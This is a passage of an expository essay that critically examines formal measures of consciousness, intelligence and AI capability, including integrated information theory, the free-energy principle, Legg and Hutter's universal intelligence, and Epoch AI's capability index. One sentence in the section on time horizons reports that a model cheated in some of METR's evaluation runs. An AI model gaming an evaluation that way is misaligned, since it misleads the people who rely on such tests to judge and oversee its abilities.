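In another objection, Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that for any network with feedback there is a network without feedback that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. The first may have a high Φ, while the second has a Φ of zero. Both would give the same answers to every question about their experience, so their reports could never show which one is conscious. Supporters accept this because they think consciousness depends on a system's internal causes, not its behaviour. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a brain. Tononi replied that such a grid would be conscious.

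The Cogitate Consortium published the largest test of integrated information theory in 2025, in *Nature*. Supporters of the theory had agreed on predictions beforehand with supporters of a rival, the global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely. The consortium showed images to 256 people for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity by three methods. Some areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image was visible, as integrated information theory predicted. But the consortium did not find the lasting synchronization among areas there that the theory also predicted. The results were no better for the workspace theory, because the burst of activity it predicted when an image disappeared was mostly absent.

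Nobody calculated Φ in this experiment. The predictions came from the theory together with assumptions about anatomy, so a supporter can blame the missing synchronization on those assumptions and keep the formula.

In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience, and critics repeated the charge in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. Tononi and his colleagues rejected the charge, as did some researchers who don't hold the theory. "Pseudoscience" is too strong a word for a theory whose supporters make testable predictions about brains and publish the failures. The critics have a stronger case against Φ, which has neither a settled formula nor a known value for any brain.

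### The free-energy principle

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has proposed a principle with an even wider range. He first offered it in the 2000s as a theory of the brain and later extended it to almost anything that persists. Its central quantity is variational free energy,

F = D(q(s)||p(s|o)) - log p(o),

where o is what a system senses, s is the hidden cause, p is the system's model of the world and q is its current estimate of the cause. The second term is the surprise of what the system senses. Relative entropy is never negative, so F is never less than that surprise.

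Suppose an animal hears a rustle. Its model assigns a probability of 1/4 to a predator being near, and the probability of a rustle is 1/2 with a predator and 1/6 without one. The overall probability of a rustle is then 1/4, which is a surprise of 2 bits. After hearing the rustle, the animal should raise its estimate that a predator is near to 1/2. If it keeps the estimate at 1/4, the relative entropy is 0.19 bit and the free energy is 2.19 bits. Changing the estimate to 1/2 lowers the free energy to 2 bits. To reduce it further, the animal has to act, perhaps by moving to a place where it will hear fewer rustles.

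Friston argues that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings will behave as if it were minimizing free energy. His argument relies on a Markov blanket, a set of states through which all influence between inside and outside must pass, such as those of a cell's membrane. The argument covers a very wide range of systems. In 2020 Manuel Baltieri and colleagues showed that even a steam engine's governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates the engine's speed, can be described as making inferences about the engine.

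Several mathematicians and physicists have found faults in the argument. In 2021 Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai gave counterexamples to Friston's original statement of a central lemma, and showed that his papers defined the Markov blanket in ways that are not equivalent. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied that these observations concerned an early formulation, and used them to specify how the states inside and outside the blanket may influence one another.

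In 2022 Miguel Aguilera and colleagues studied simple linear systems and found that the free energy principle's conditions held only in a narrow range of cases, which lacked the asymmetry between sensing and acting that is typical of living things. They also found that a key step treats the change in a system's average state as if it were the average of its changes, which isn't generally correct. Conor Heins and Da Costa responded by deriving the conditions under which sparse connections do and don't produce a Markov blanket. Friston and his colleagues have since restated the principle in terms of a system's whole path through time, which avoids assuming a steady state. The principle now does better on the limits test than it did in 2020, but each condition its defenders add reduces the generality that made it attractive.

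Friston says that researchers can test only whether particular systems conform to the principle, not the principle itself. He compares it to the principle of least action in mechanics, which yields no predictions until a physicist supplies the energies of a particular system. This fits Humphreys's account of templates, in which all the empirical content lies in the mapping.

Particular models based on the free-energy principle can yield predictions. In 2023 Takuya Isomura, Friston and colleagues fitted one to the early responses of rat neurons in a dish as the neurons received mixtures of two hidden signals. They then used it to predict, with fair success, how the connections between the neurons would change as the network learned to tell the signals apart. This supports their model of the neurons, but if the predictions had failed, they could have tried a different model without giving up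 the principle.

The free energy principle fails Kitcher's demand for stringency if a theorist can find, for any system that persists, some model p under which the system minimizes free energy. Calling the system a free-energy minimizer then adds nothing to saying that it persists. By Myrvold's measure, an observation that is equally probable whether or not a hypothesis is true gives that hypothesis zero bits of support. Free energy isn't a common scale either, because its value depends on p, so a bacterium and a brain that both have a free energy of 2 bits need not be alike in any way. The principle would gain support as a unifier if somebody fixed the rule for choosing p on one kind of system and then used that rule to predict the behaviour of a very different kind.

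## Intelligence: measures defined by a formula

Φ and free energy both depend on choices that their supporters have been unable to settle. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define a measure of intelligence without such choices. They averaged an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many such environments, so the average needs weights, which Legg and Hutter based on Kolmogorov complexity.

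### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings have no pattern that a shorter program could use. There are far fewer short programs than strings, so at most about one string in a thousand has a program even 10 bits shorter than itself.

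Unlike entropy, which describes a source, complexity describes a single string. Shannon had to decide whether to treat the digits of π as random, but the first million digits have a low complexity whichever he chose, because a short program computes them. For strings that come from a random source, the two measures are nearly equal. A run of 1,000 tosses of the coin that lands heads one time in ten typically has a complexity of about 469 bits, plus the length of a program to decode it.

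The same task can take a short program in one language and a long one in another, so the definition has to name a language, called the reference machine. The choice has a limited effect, because any general-purpose language can run an interpreter for any other. If two languages can each interpret the other with a program of 1,000 bits, a string's complexity in one differs from its complexity in the other by at most 1,000 bits. For a string whose complexity is a million bits, that is a tenth of one per cent. This result is called the invariance theorem.

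### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions, including a person pressing buttons. Its universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^-K(μ) V(π,μ),

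where π is the agent and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π,μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, and no environment may pay more than 1 in total. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so each additional bit of complexity halves its weight.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. Anyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the formula 2k⁴ - 20k³ + 70k² - 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

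The measure ranks several example agents sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that records which action has earned the best reward after each observation does better. A version that also remembers its previous action does better still, since it can learn to alternate between two actions when alternating is rewarded. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

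Legg and Hutter's measure could be seen as the entropy of its field. Shannon ignored what messages mean, and Legg and Hutter ignore what an agent is made of, which senses it has and what its goals are about. Every general model of computation proposed so far can compute the same functions, so the measure's list of environments does not seem to reflect any particular culture or species. The measure also has an upper limit, which AIXI reaches much as an ideal code reaches the entropy.

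The likeness to the coding theorem is weaker than it looks. The theorem uses entropy to answer a question that people can ask without having heard of entropy, which is how short a file can be, whereas AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes Υ. Υ does answer one independent question, which is how much reward an agent should expect if somebody picks its environment by running a random program. Nobody has shown that the tasks people want machines to do arise in that way.

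### Two languages and two rankings

Changing the reference machine rescales the weight of each environment by a different factor. This differs from changing the base of a logarithm, which rescales every entropy by the same factor and so cannot change which of two sources has more entropy.

Suppose there are only two environments. A switching game, adapted from one of Legg and Hutter's, rewards an agent whenever its action differs from its previous one, and a repeating game rewards it whenever it repeats its previous action. A restless agent scores 0.9 in the switching game and 0.2 in the repeating game, while a steady agent scores 0.3 and 0.8. In one programming language, the shortest program for the switching game is 3 bits long and the shortest for the repeating game is 5, which gives weights of 1/8 and 1/32. In a second language, the lengths are swapped.

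| Reference language | Restless agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Switching game 3 bits, repeating game 5 | 0.119 | 0.063 |
| Switching game 5 bits, repeating game 3 | 0.053 | 0.109 |

The restless agent is nearly twice as intelligent in the first language and about half as intelligent in the second. Both languages are valid, and the complexity of each game differs by only 2 bits between them, well within the bound given by the invariance theorem.

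The choice of language matters little for the complexity of long strings, because the theorem limits its effect to a fixed number of bits. In Υ, however, the complexity is an exponent, so a difference of 2 bits multiplies a weight by 4 and a difference of 1,000 bits by 2^1000. The simplest environments also have the largest weights, and a fixed difference is large compared with their complexity. Testing the agents in more environments, or for longer, would improve the estimates of their scores in one language but would not bring the scores in two languages closer together.

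Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a change of reference machine can change the ranking. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. It uses an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, and any other leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. If the reference machine has a very short program for this environment, the environment can have 99.9 per cent of the total weight. An agent that happens to begin with the right action then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001.

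They can choose which action leads to hell so that any given AIXI scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. They use a related construction, which sends an agent to hell whenever it departs from a chosen policy, to prove that any computable policy, including doing nothing, can be brought as close as one likes to the highest possible score by choosing a suitable reference machine. They call the measure "entirely subjective". Their version of the measure differs slightly from the original in giving less weight to later rewards, but the heaven and hell construction does not depend on this difference.

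Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Such an agent would rank higher in every language, just as one habitat ranks above another at every order when their diversity profiles do not cross. For any two agents that behave differently, one can construct an environment that leads up to the point where their actions first differ, then rewards either one and punishes the other.

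### What defenders reply

A defender can reasonably object that nobody would choose a language with a built-in hell. Legg and Hutter proposed allowing only simple reference machines, and expected that the choice among them would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but a natural machine has proved hard to define. Markus Müller imagined moving at random from one machine to another, with moves more likely when the interpreter is short. The natural machines would be those where this walk spends most of its time in the long run, but Müller found that the walk never settles into stable proportions. Leike and Hutter describe his attempt as remarkable but unsuccessful.

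Another suggestion is to accept only languages that have short interpreters to and from a trusted one, but somebody then has to choose the trusted language. A rigged language can also meet this requirement easily in one direction. In Leike and Hutter's construction, with a threshold of one in a thousand, a program in the ordinary language needs only about 10 extra bits to run in the rigged one. The interpreter in the other direction is longer because it has to contain the favoured policy. Limiting the length of both interpreters would exclude the most absurd cases, but it would not settle the toy example, in which the languages differ by 2 bits.

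Nobody can calculate Υ either, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Legg and Hutter reply that Υ is meant as a definition of intelligence, not a test of it. Similarly, mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any computable regularity, and statisticians check real sequences for as many regularities as they can. If the definition were a fixed list of checks, somebody could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good reply, and Legg and Veness (2011) began work on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. A tester could write random programs, run the agent in the environments they describe and weight the results. But the programs have to be written in some language, so the approximation still depends on the choice of language, as Υ does.

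In José Hernández-Orallo's narrower C-Test, people continue series such as a, d, g, j. He calculates the complexity of each series with a computable substitute that also counts running time, and uses only series for which one continuation has a much simpler explanation than any other. This makes the right answer less sensitive to the reference machine, but it excludes every problem whose answer depends on which reasonable language is chosen. Legg and Hutter object that the C-Test is static, since the person taking it never acts on an environment.

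The remaining objection is to the use of rewards. Legg and Hutter use them, as animal researchers do, because one cannot assume that the agent understands instructions. They admit that this mixes up solving a task with working out what the task is. An able agent with aims of its own also scores badly. A chess master who always lets a child win collects no reward for winning, and so scores the same as someone who plays badly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. The toy example gives another reason to doubt that justification, because which game counts as simpler depends on the language.

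Universal intelligence therefore fails the inputs test until somebody justifies a reference machine, and it fails interchangeability because changing from one reasonable machine to another can reverse its rankings. No law converts it into any independently measured quantity. Its limits are well stated, and its inventors published most of them.

### Efficiency in acquiring skill

The AI researcher François Chollet puts efficiency at the core of intelligence, whereas Legg and Hutter saw no reason to include it in a definition. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill is only the product of intelligence, and that a developer can give a system as much skill as desired through enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, taking account of its prior knowledge, its experience and how far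 the tasks differ from what it has met before. By this definition, if two systems become equally good at the same tasks, the one that started with less knowledge and practised less is more intelligent.

Chollet's own formula expresses these terms with Kolmogorov complexity, but *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) notes that researchers could quantify them in other ways. A simplified version, which divides skill by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, shows how the ranking of two systems can depend on the way the terms are measured. Suppose both systems reach the same skill, the first with 900 bits of prior knowledge and 100 bits of experience, and the second with 100 bits of prior knowledge and 1,000 of experience. The first is more efficient, with a total of 1,000 bits against 1,100. In a language that needs 300 more bits to describe the first system's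 prior knowledge, its total is 1,300 and the second system is more efficient.

This is a milder form of the old dependence on the reference machine. The extra bits appear here in a sum rather than in an exponent, so they matter less as the amounts of knowledge and experience grow. In practice, the harder problem is measuring those amounts at all. Nobody knows how many bits of relevant knowledge a child is born with, or how much of a language model's training is relevant to a particular puzzle.

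Someone also has to choose the tasks, and Chollet accepts that any measure of intelligence is tied to a scope. For general AI he proposes the human scope, with prior knowledge similar to a person's, and he designed the ARC-AGI puzzles as a practical test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. The doubt seems right, because a newly built system and an expert one could learn equally efficiently, yet an employer who needed the work done today would prefer the expert one.

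Chollet's definition is clearer about its limits than universal intelligence because it specifies its scope, and it is not meant to rank a person against a fly. It has no theorem or exchange rate behind it. Its main contribution is an explanation of why skill alone is a misleading measure of intelligence, and that explanation does not require a number.

### Thermodynamic intelligence

Two recent proposals borrow from physics, where entropy can be converted to energy. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) divides the useful structure that a system gains, in bits, by the work it dissipates while learning. Multiplying this ratio by Landauer's kT ln 2, which converts bits to joules, gives a pure number that researchers can compare across temperatures. The conversion cannot identify which bits are useful. A trained system that has stopped learning gains no useful structure, so its efficiency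 is zero. The paper adds that the system's intelligence is not zero, and uses separate measures for the structure already acquired and for behaviour.

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, claims a universal scale that runs from passive matter to Maxwell's demon. He starts from the idea that an intelligent system makes unlikely but worthwhile things happen. The user of the measure first specifies a baseline, which gives the probabilities of events if the system does nothing, and then a set of outcomes that are valid but rare. If the set has probability δ under the baseline and P with the system at work, the system's score is

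(P - δ)/δ.

If a valid outcome would happen by itself one time in a thousand, and a controller brings it about half the time, the controller's score is (0.5 - 0.001)/0.001, or 499.

Chattopadhyay proves that a high score requires an accurate internal model if the system can raise the probability of any one future only by a limited factor. If that factor is at most 101 and the system's model identifies half of the rare valid set, the score cannot exceed 50. The proof is sound, but the score and the model's accuracy both depend on which futures the user has called valid.

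The published scores depend heavily on such choices. Passive gas gets 0, simple controllers 1 to 99, the language model GPT-5 about 6 × 10^13 and an expert human writer 5 × 10^14. Chattopadhyay calculated the writer's score without testing any writers. He takes an existing estimate that there are 5 × 10^21 interpretable English sentences, and supposes that 10 million of them are exemplary, 5,000 from each of 2,000 great books. He then assumes that an expert asked for an exemplary sentence always produces one, and divides the first count by the second to get the score. A device that only repeats a single line from one of those books would get the same score as the expert, because it also produces an exemplary sentence every time.

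Chattopadhyay compares the entropy rate of GPT-5's prose, 0.74 bits a character, with 0.77 for books in the Project Gutenberg library. The difference is 3 bits over a sentence of 100 characters, so he estimates that GPT-5 is one eighth as likely as the expert to write an exemplary sentence. He calls this an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the method can produce probabilities greater than 1. Someone typing letters and spaces at random has an entropy rate of 4.75 bits a character, which would make them about 2^398 times as likely as the expert to write an exemplary sentence, although the expert's probability is already 1. Chattopadhyay himself warns elsewhere in the paper that unpredictable text can be worthless.

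The measure is easier to justify for Maxwell's demon, because the score is connected to a physical quantity. If a demon reliably lowers the entropy of a gas by ΔS, the logarithm of its score is about ΔS/k, so a reduction of 10^-19 joules per kelvin gives a score of about 10^3146. But the score also depends on the size of the box. If two demons apply the same sorting rule, one to a cubic centimetre of air and the other to a cubic millimetre, the logarithm of the first demon's score is 1,000 times that of the second. Few people would call the first demon more intelligent for that reason.

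Chattopadhyay says that choosing a baseline, valid outcomes and a resolution is a condition of measurement, not a defect. By stating these conditions, he passes the test of limits. His argument is fair for comparing two controllers on one task, but it does not support a universal scale. A thermostat's baseline has nothing in common with a novelist's, so putting both scores on one axis fails the tests of inputs and interchangeability. The exchange rate that holds for Maxwell's demon has no counterpart for text.

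### Bi-predictability

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, use mutual information directly. For a system in state S that takes action A and ends in state S', they define bi-predictability as

P = I(S,A;S') / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S')).

They prove that P cannot exceed 1/2 in any classical system. Mutual information is at most the smaller of the two entropies, which is at most half their sum. The limit therefore follows from dividing by that sum, and it applies equally to thermostats, poems and share prices.

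They also report that P falls below 1/2 once a system chooses its actions. A simulated double pendulum, which makes no choices, scored about 0.48, and a trained program controlling a simulated running robot scored 0.33. But the drop is partly built into their definition of agency, which requires that predicting the outcome from the state and action be harder or easier than inferring the state and action from the outcome. P reaches 1/2 only when both the prediction and the inference are certain. Neither is then harder than the other, so no system that meets the requirement can score 1/2. A clerk who freely chooses what to write in a ledger that preserves every entry would score 1/2, and so would not count as an agent under their definition.

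The value 0.33 does not indicate intelligence either. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and somebody tosses a coin to decide whether to press its switch. The lamp's state, the decision and the new state each have an entropy of 1 bit, and the first two determine the third. P is therefore 1/3, about the same as for the trained program. This system also meets the paper's three conditions for agency, since the lamp's state does not determine whether the switch is pressed, pressing it affects the outcome, and one cannot tell from the outcome whether it was pressed.

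For continuous systems, P depends on how finely the researcher divides each variable. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge this, and used 16 intervals per variable to analyse the pendulum. They define an intelligent system as one that learns, monitors its own P and changes what it can sense or do when P deteriorates, so a high P alone is not enough. They conclude that current AI has agency without intelligence, chiefly because no current system calculates P. They note that the thalamus, a part of the brain, receives copies of sensory and motor signals, but they do not claim that it calculates P, so it is unclear whether people would qualify as intelligent.

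P looks more useful as an alarm. Hafez and colleagues disturbed the simulated robot in 168 trials, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to its sensors. Monitoring P and three related quantities detected 89 per cent of the disturbances, while monitoring the reward detected 44 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours P, because any of four signals could raise the alarm in the first case and only one could in the second. P alone still reacted in less than half the time the reward took. In conversations between language models, P tracked the similarity of successive texts in 29 of 34 conditions, but it tracked the quality of the answers, as judged by another model, in only 15. A follow-up, *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026), presents P mainly as a way to monitor deployed agents. An engineer who compares a system with its own past behaviour needs only a fixed way of calculating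 P, so P easily passes the inputs test for that purpose, but it fails interchangeability as a measure of agency or intelligence across systems.

### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) begins by criticising entropy and Kolmogorov complexity for assuming an observer with unlimited computing power. For example, a cryptographic generator can stretch a random 256-bit key into a billion binary digits. The digits have an entropy of at most 256 bits and a complexity not much greater, but no practical program without the key can tell them from a billion coin tosses.

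Both measures can also understate what a program has learned. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. By either measure it gained almost no information, because the rules and the training method are short and everything else follows from them. Yet it ended with a large network that plays better than any person. By the chain rule, a text also has the same entropy backwards as forwards, but language models learn English better when they read it forwards.

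Finzi and colleagues limit the observer's computing time. They look for the shortest description of the data that consists of a model, which must run within the time limit, and the data encoded with that model. The length of the model is the epiplexity, the structure that the observer can learn. The length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to the observer. The generator's billion digits have almost no epiplexity and about a billion bits of time-bounded entropy.

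A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to track a model's average surprise as it trains. Suppose the surprise falls steadily from 10 bits a word to 6 over the first million words and then stays there. The surprise in excess of 6 bits a word adds up to 2 million bits, which is the estimate of epiplexity. The remaining 6 bits a word are the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity would be near zero for words drawn at random, because the surprise would never fall much, and also for one word repeated forever, because the surprise would fall almost at once. The entropies of these two texts are at opposite extremes.

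Epiplexity depends on the observer's computing budget, but Finzi and colleagues make that budget part of the definition. Two laboratories with different computers can assign different values to the same data and both be right, like Jaynes's two physicists with their argon. Epiplexity does fairly well on inputs and limits, provided that researchers state the budget and the kind of model they used. Unlike entropy, it also leads to the prediction that a model can learn more from the same data in a different order. In experiments by Finzi and colleagues, some orderings worsened training loss but improved performance on unfamiliar tasks.

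Epiplexity is a measure of data, not a score for intelligence. It is meant to help developers choose training data, and the evidence so far shows that it correlates with how well models generalize. As Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, it does not measure whether the structure a model learns is relevant to a particular task. A collection of chess games and a collection of court judgments could therefore have the same epiplexity without being equally good training data for a legal assistant.

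## AI capability: scores fitted to many benchmarks

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence first and then looked for ways to test it. Most work on AI capability starts with test results instead. Developers publish results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers look for a number that accounts for them. A prominent example is the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index.

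### One scale for models and tests

The method gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(-α(C - D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it. The slope of the curve relating score to capability depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the curve is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

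Ho and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts a score of 14 per cent for GPT-4 and 79 per cent for GPT-5. A computer finds the values by adjusting them all together until the predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible pairs. Despite these gaps, two models never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were scored on both benchmarks.

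The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because predictions stay the same if we add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale of its published index by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The highest score so far is 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

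Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That depends on the shape of the curve, which Ho and colleagues chose because it is simple and roughly matches how scores rise. Replacing every value x on the index with 2^(x/10), and reshaping the curves to match, would leave every prediction and ranking unchanged. But the equal steps from 130 to 140 to 150 would become successive doublings, and steady progress would look like acceleration. The data therefore support the order of the models much better than the distances between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same point about IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

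### What the index predicts

The formula accounts for an average of 81 per cent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent on those with more than 25. These are good results for a method that describes each model with one number.

The index also correlates with a measure that was not used to fit it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 per cent of the models METR had tested, then checked it on the rest, where it accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accounted for 75 per cent on its own, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough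 data was 62 per cent.

Points on the index seem to convert into time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, and Ho and colleagues' line puts GPT-5 at about 3 hours. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162, which is 12 points higher than GPT-5. Its horizon should therefore be about 16 hours.

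METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, published in June 2026, was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The prediction of 16 hours is close to the lowest figure, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. No index can predict the horizon more precisely than that until METR decides how to score those runs.

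The rate also depends on which models developers happened to build, so it resembles Hyman's milliseconds per bit more than Boltzmann's constant. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that the rate already misleads outside the tests. Using data from inside OpenAI, the paper finds that the length of real tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. One likely reason is that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and much real work is messier.

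### The general factor in people

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what it means when one number accounts for many test scores. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, even those as different as French and music. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, contributes to every test, and that each test also requires an ability specific to it.

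Spearman's theory gives each test a weight for how strongly it depends on g, and predicts that the correlation between any two tests is the product of their weights. Tests with weights of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, should have a correlation of 0.72. A whole table of correlations that follows this pattern suggests that g exists but does not prove it.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that correlations between test scores do not prove that a general ability exists. He made up scores by throwing dice, with no general ability behind them, and obtained the same pattern of correlations. In his account, the mind has a very large number of small, independent abilities. Each test draws on a random sample of them, and tests correlate because their samples overlap.

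Suppose there are 1,000 such abilities. Four tests can then fit either theory.

| Test | Weight on g, for Spearman | Share of the 1,000 abilities, for Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.9 | 81 per cent |
| Arithmetic | 0.8 | 64 per cent |
| Puzzles | 0.7 | 49 per cent |
| Memory | 0.6 | 36 per cent |

The vocabulary test uses 810 abilities and the arithmetic test uses 640, and they share about 518. The correlation between two such sums is the number of shared abilities divided by the square root of 810 × 640, which again gives 0.72. The correlations for the other five pairs also match, so an investigator could not determine which theory is right from the correlations between these tests, however much data they had.

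Han van der Maas and colleagues described another possibility in 2006. Abilities can start out unrelated and help one another grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books. Suppose two abilities have natural limits that are unrelated across people, and each ability ends up at its own limit plus half the level of the other. Their final levels then have a correlation of 0.8 without any common cause. In this model, training one ability would also improve the other, which in Thomson's account happens only where the tests share abilities.

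### Why benchmarks agree

AI models' scores leave the same question open. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks always put the models in the same order. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding (median 0.68), as between benchmarks of the same kind (median 0.79).

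Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, as Epoch AI points out. Suppose two unrelated skills each improve by 10 points a year, and models released at the same time differ on each skill independently, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between the skills is then 0.89 among models released evenly over five years, but 0.08 among models released within the same six months. The high correlation helps in judging whether next year's models will be better, but helps little in choosing between two models on sale today.

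Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions in the scores. The combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation accounts for about half of it and gives every benchmark a positive weight. A second combination, which captures much less of the variation, gives high scores to models that are good at long tasks on a computer but poor at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude.

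Two explanations fit this result. Models may have one underlying ability, so that a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. Or they may have many separate abilities, and developers pay to improve them all because their customers want them all. Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. It takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic's investment in coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence for the contingent world.

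A good fit therefore shows that one number summarizes most of the differences among the models built so far, but not that the number measures a cause of those differences. If there is one underlying ability, the index should also predict performance on a task that nobody has trained a model to do, but it may not if developers have improved many abilities separately. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that was not in any model's training data and checking whether it follows the general trend. This could help decide between the two explanations, but it is difficult because outsiders do not know what the training data contained.

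### Equal scores and unequal models

Even among current models, one number leaves out differences that matter to a buyer. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. When Lee fitted the index to software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A company choosing a model for programming by its overall score would have bought GPT-6 Astra, the weaker of the two at software engineering by Epoch AI's own data.

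Differences of this kind can also matter to governments. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, found that the latest ones were well above its earlier trend for hacking skill. Epoch's index stayed close to its own trend until November, when Fable 5.2 pushed it above. An official who relied on the index alone would have missed the change in the spring.

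A single model's score on a single test can also vary with the harness, the software that presents the task to the model and carries out its moves. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzles, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, obtained this figure with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare developers.

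Both figures are correct, because each describes a different combination of model and harness. Perrier lists this dependence on context among the features that make AI harder to measure than length or mass. Another is that a system may change after it is measured. A published score is meaningful only with a description of the harness, the time allowed and the rule on cheating.

Scores close to 100 per cent cause a further problem for the index. With a slope of 1, a score of 62.7 per cent puts a model half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty, 99 per cent puts it 4.6 units above, and 99.9 per cent puts it 6.9 units above. A perfect score would require infinite capability, so anyone fitting the curve must replace it with a slightly lower one. Epoch AI switched in November 2026 to a fitting method that attaches probabilities to comparisons. For example, Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a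 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Within a week Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that the results depend on the replacement value.

The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty makes its questions count twice, even though no model's answers have changed. The chain rule keeps entropy the same under arbitrary splits of this kind, but the index has no equivalent safeguard. The remedy is to fit the curve to individual questions, as psychologists do in item response theory, the method that inspired the index. The data for this are scarce because developers often publish only total scores.

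### Text prediction as a measure of intelligence

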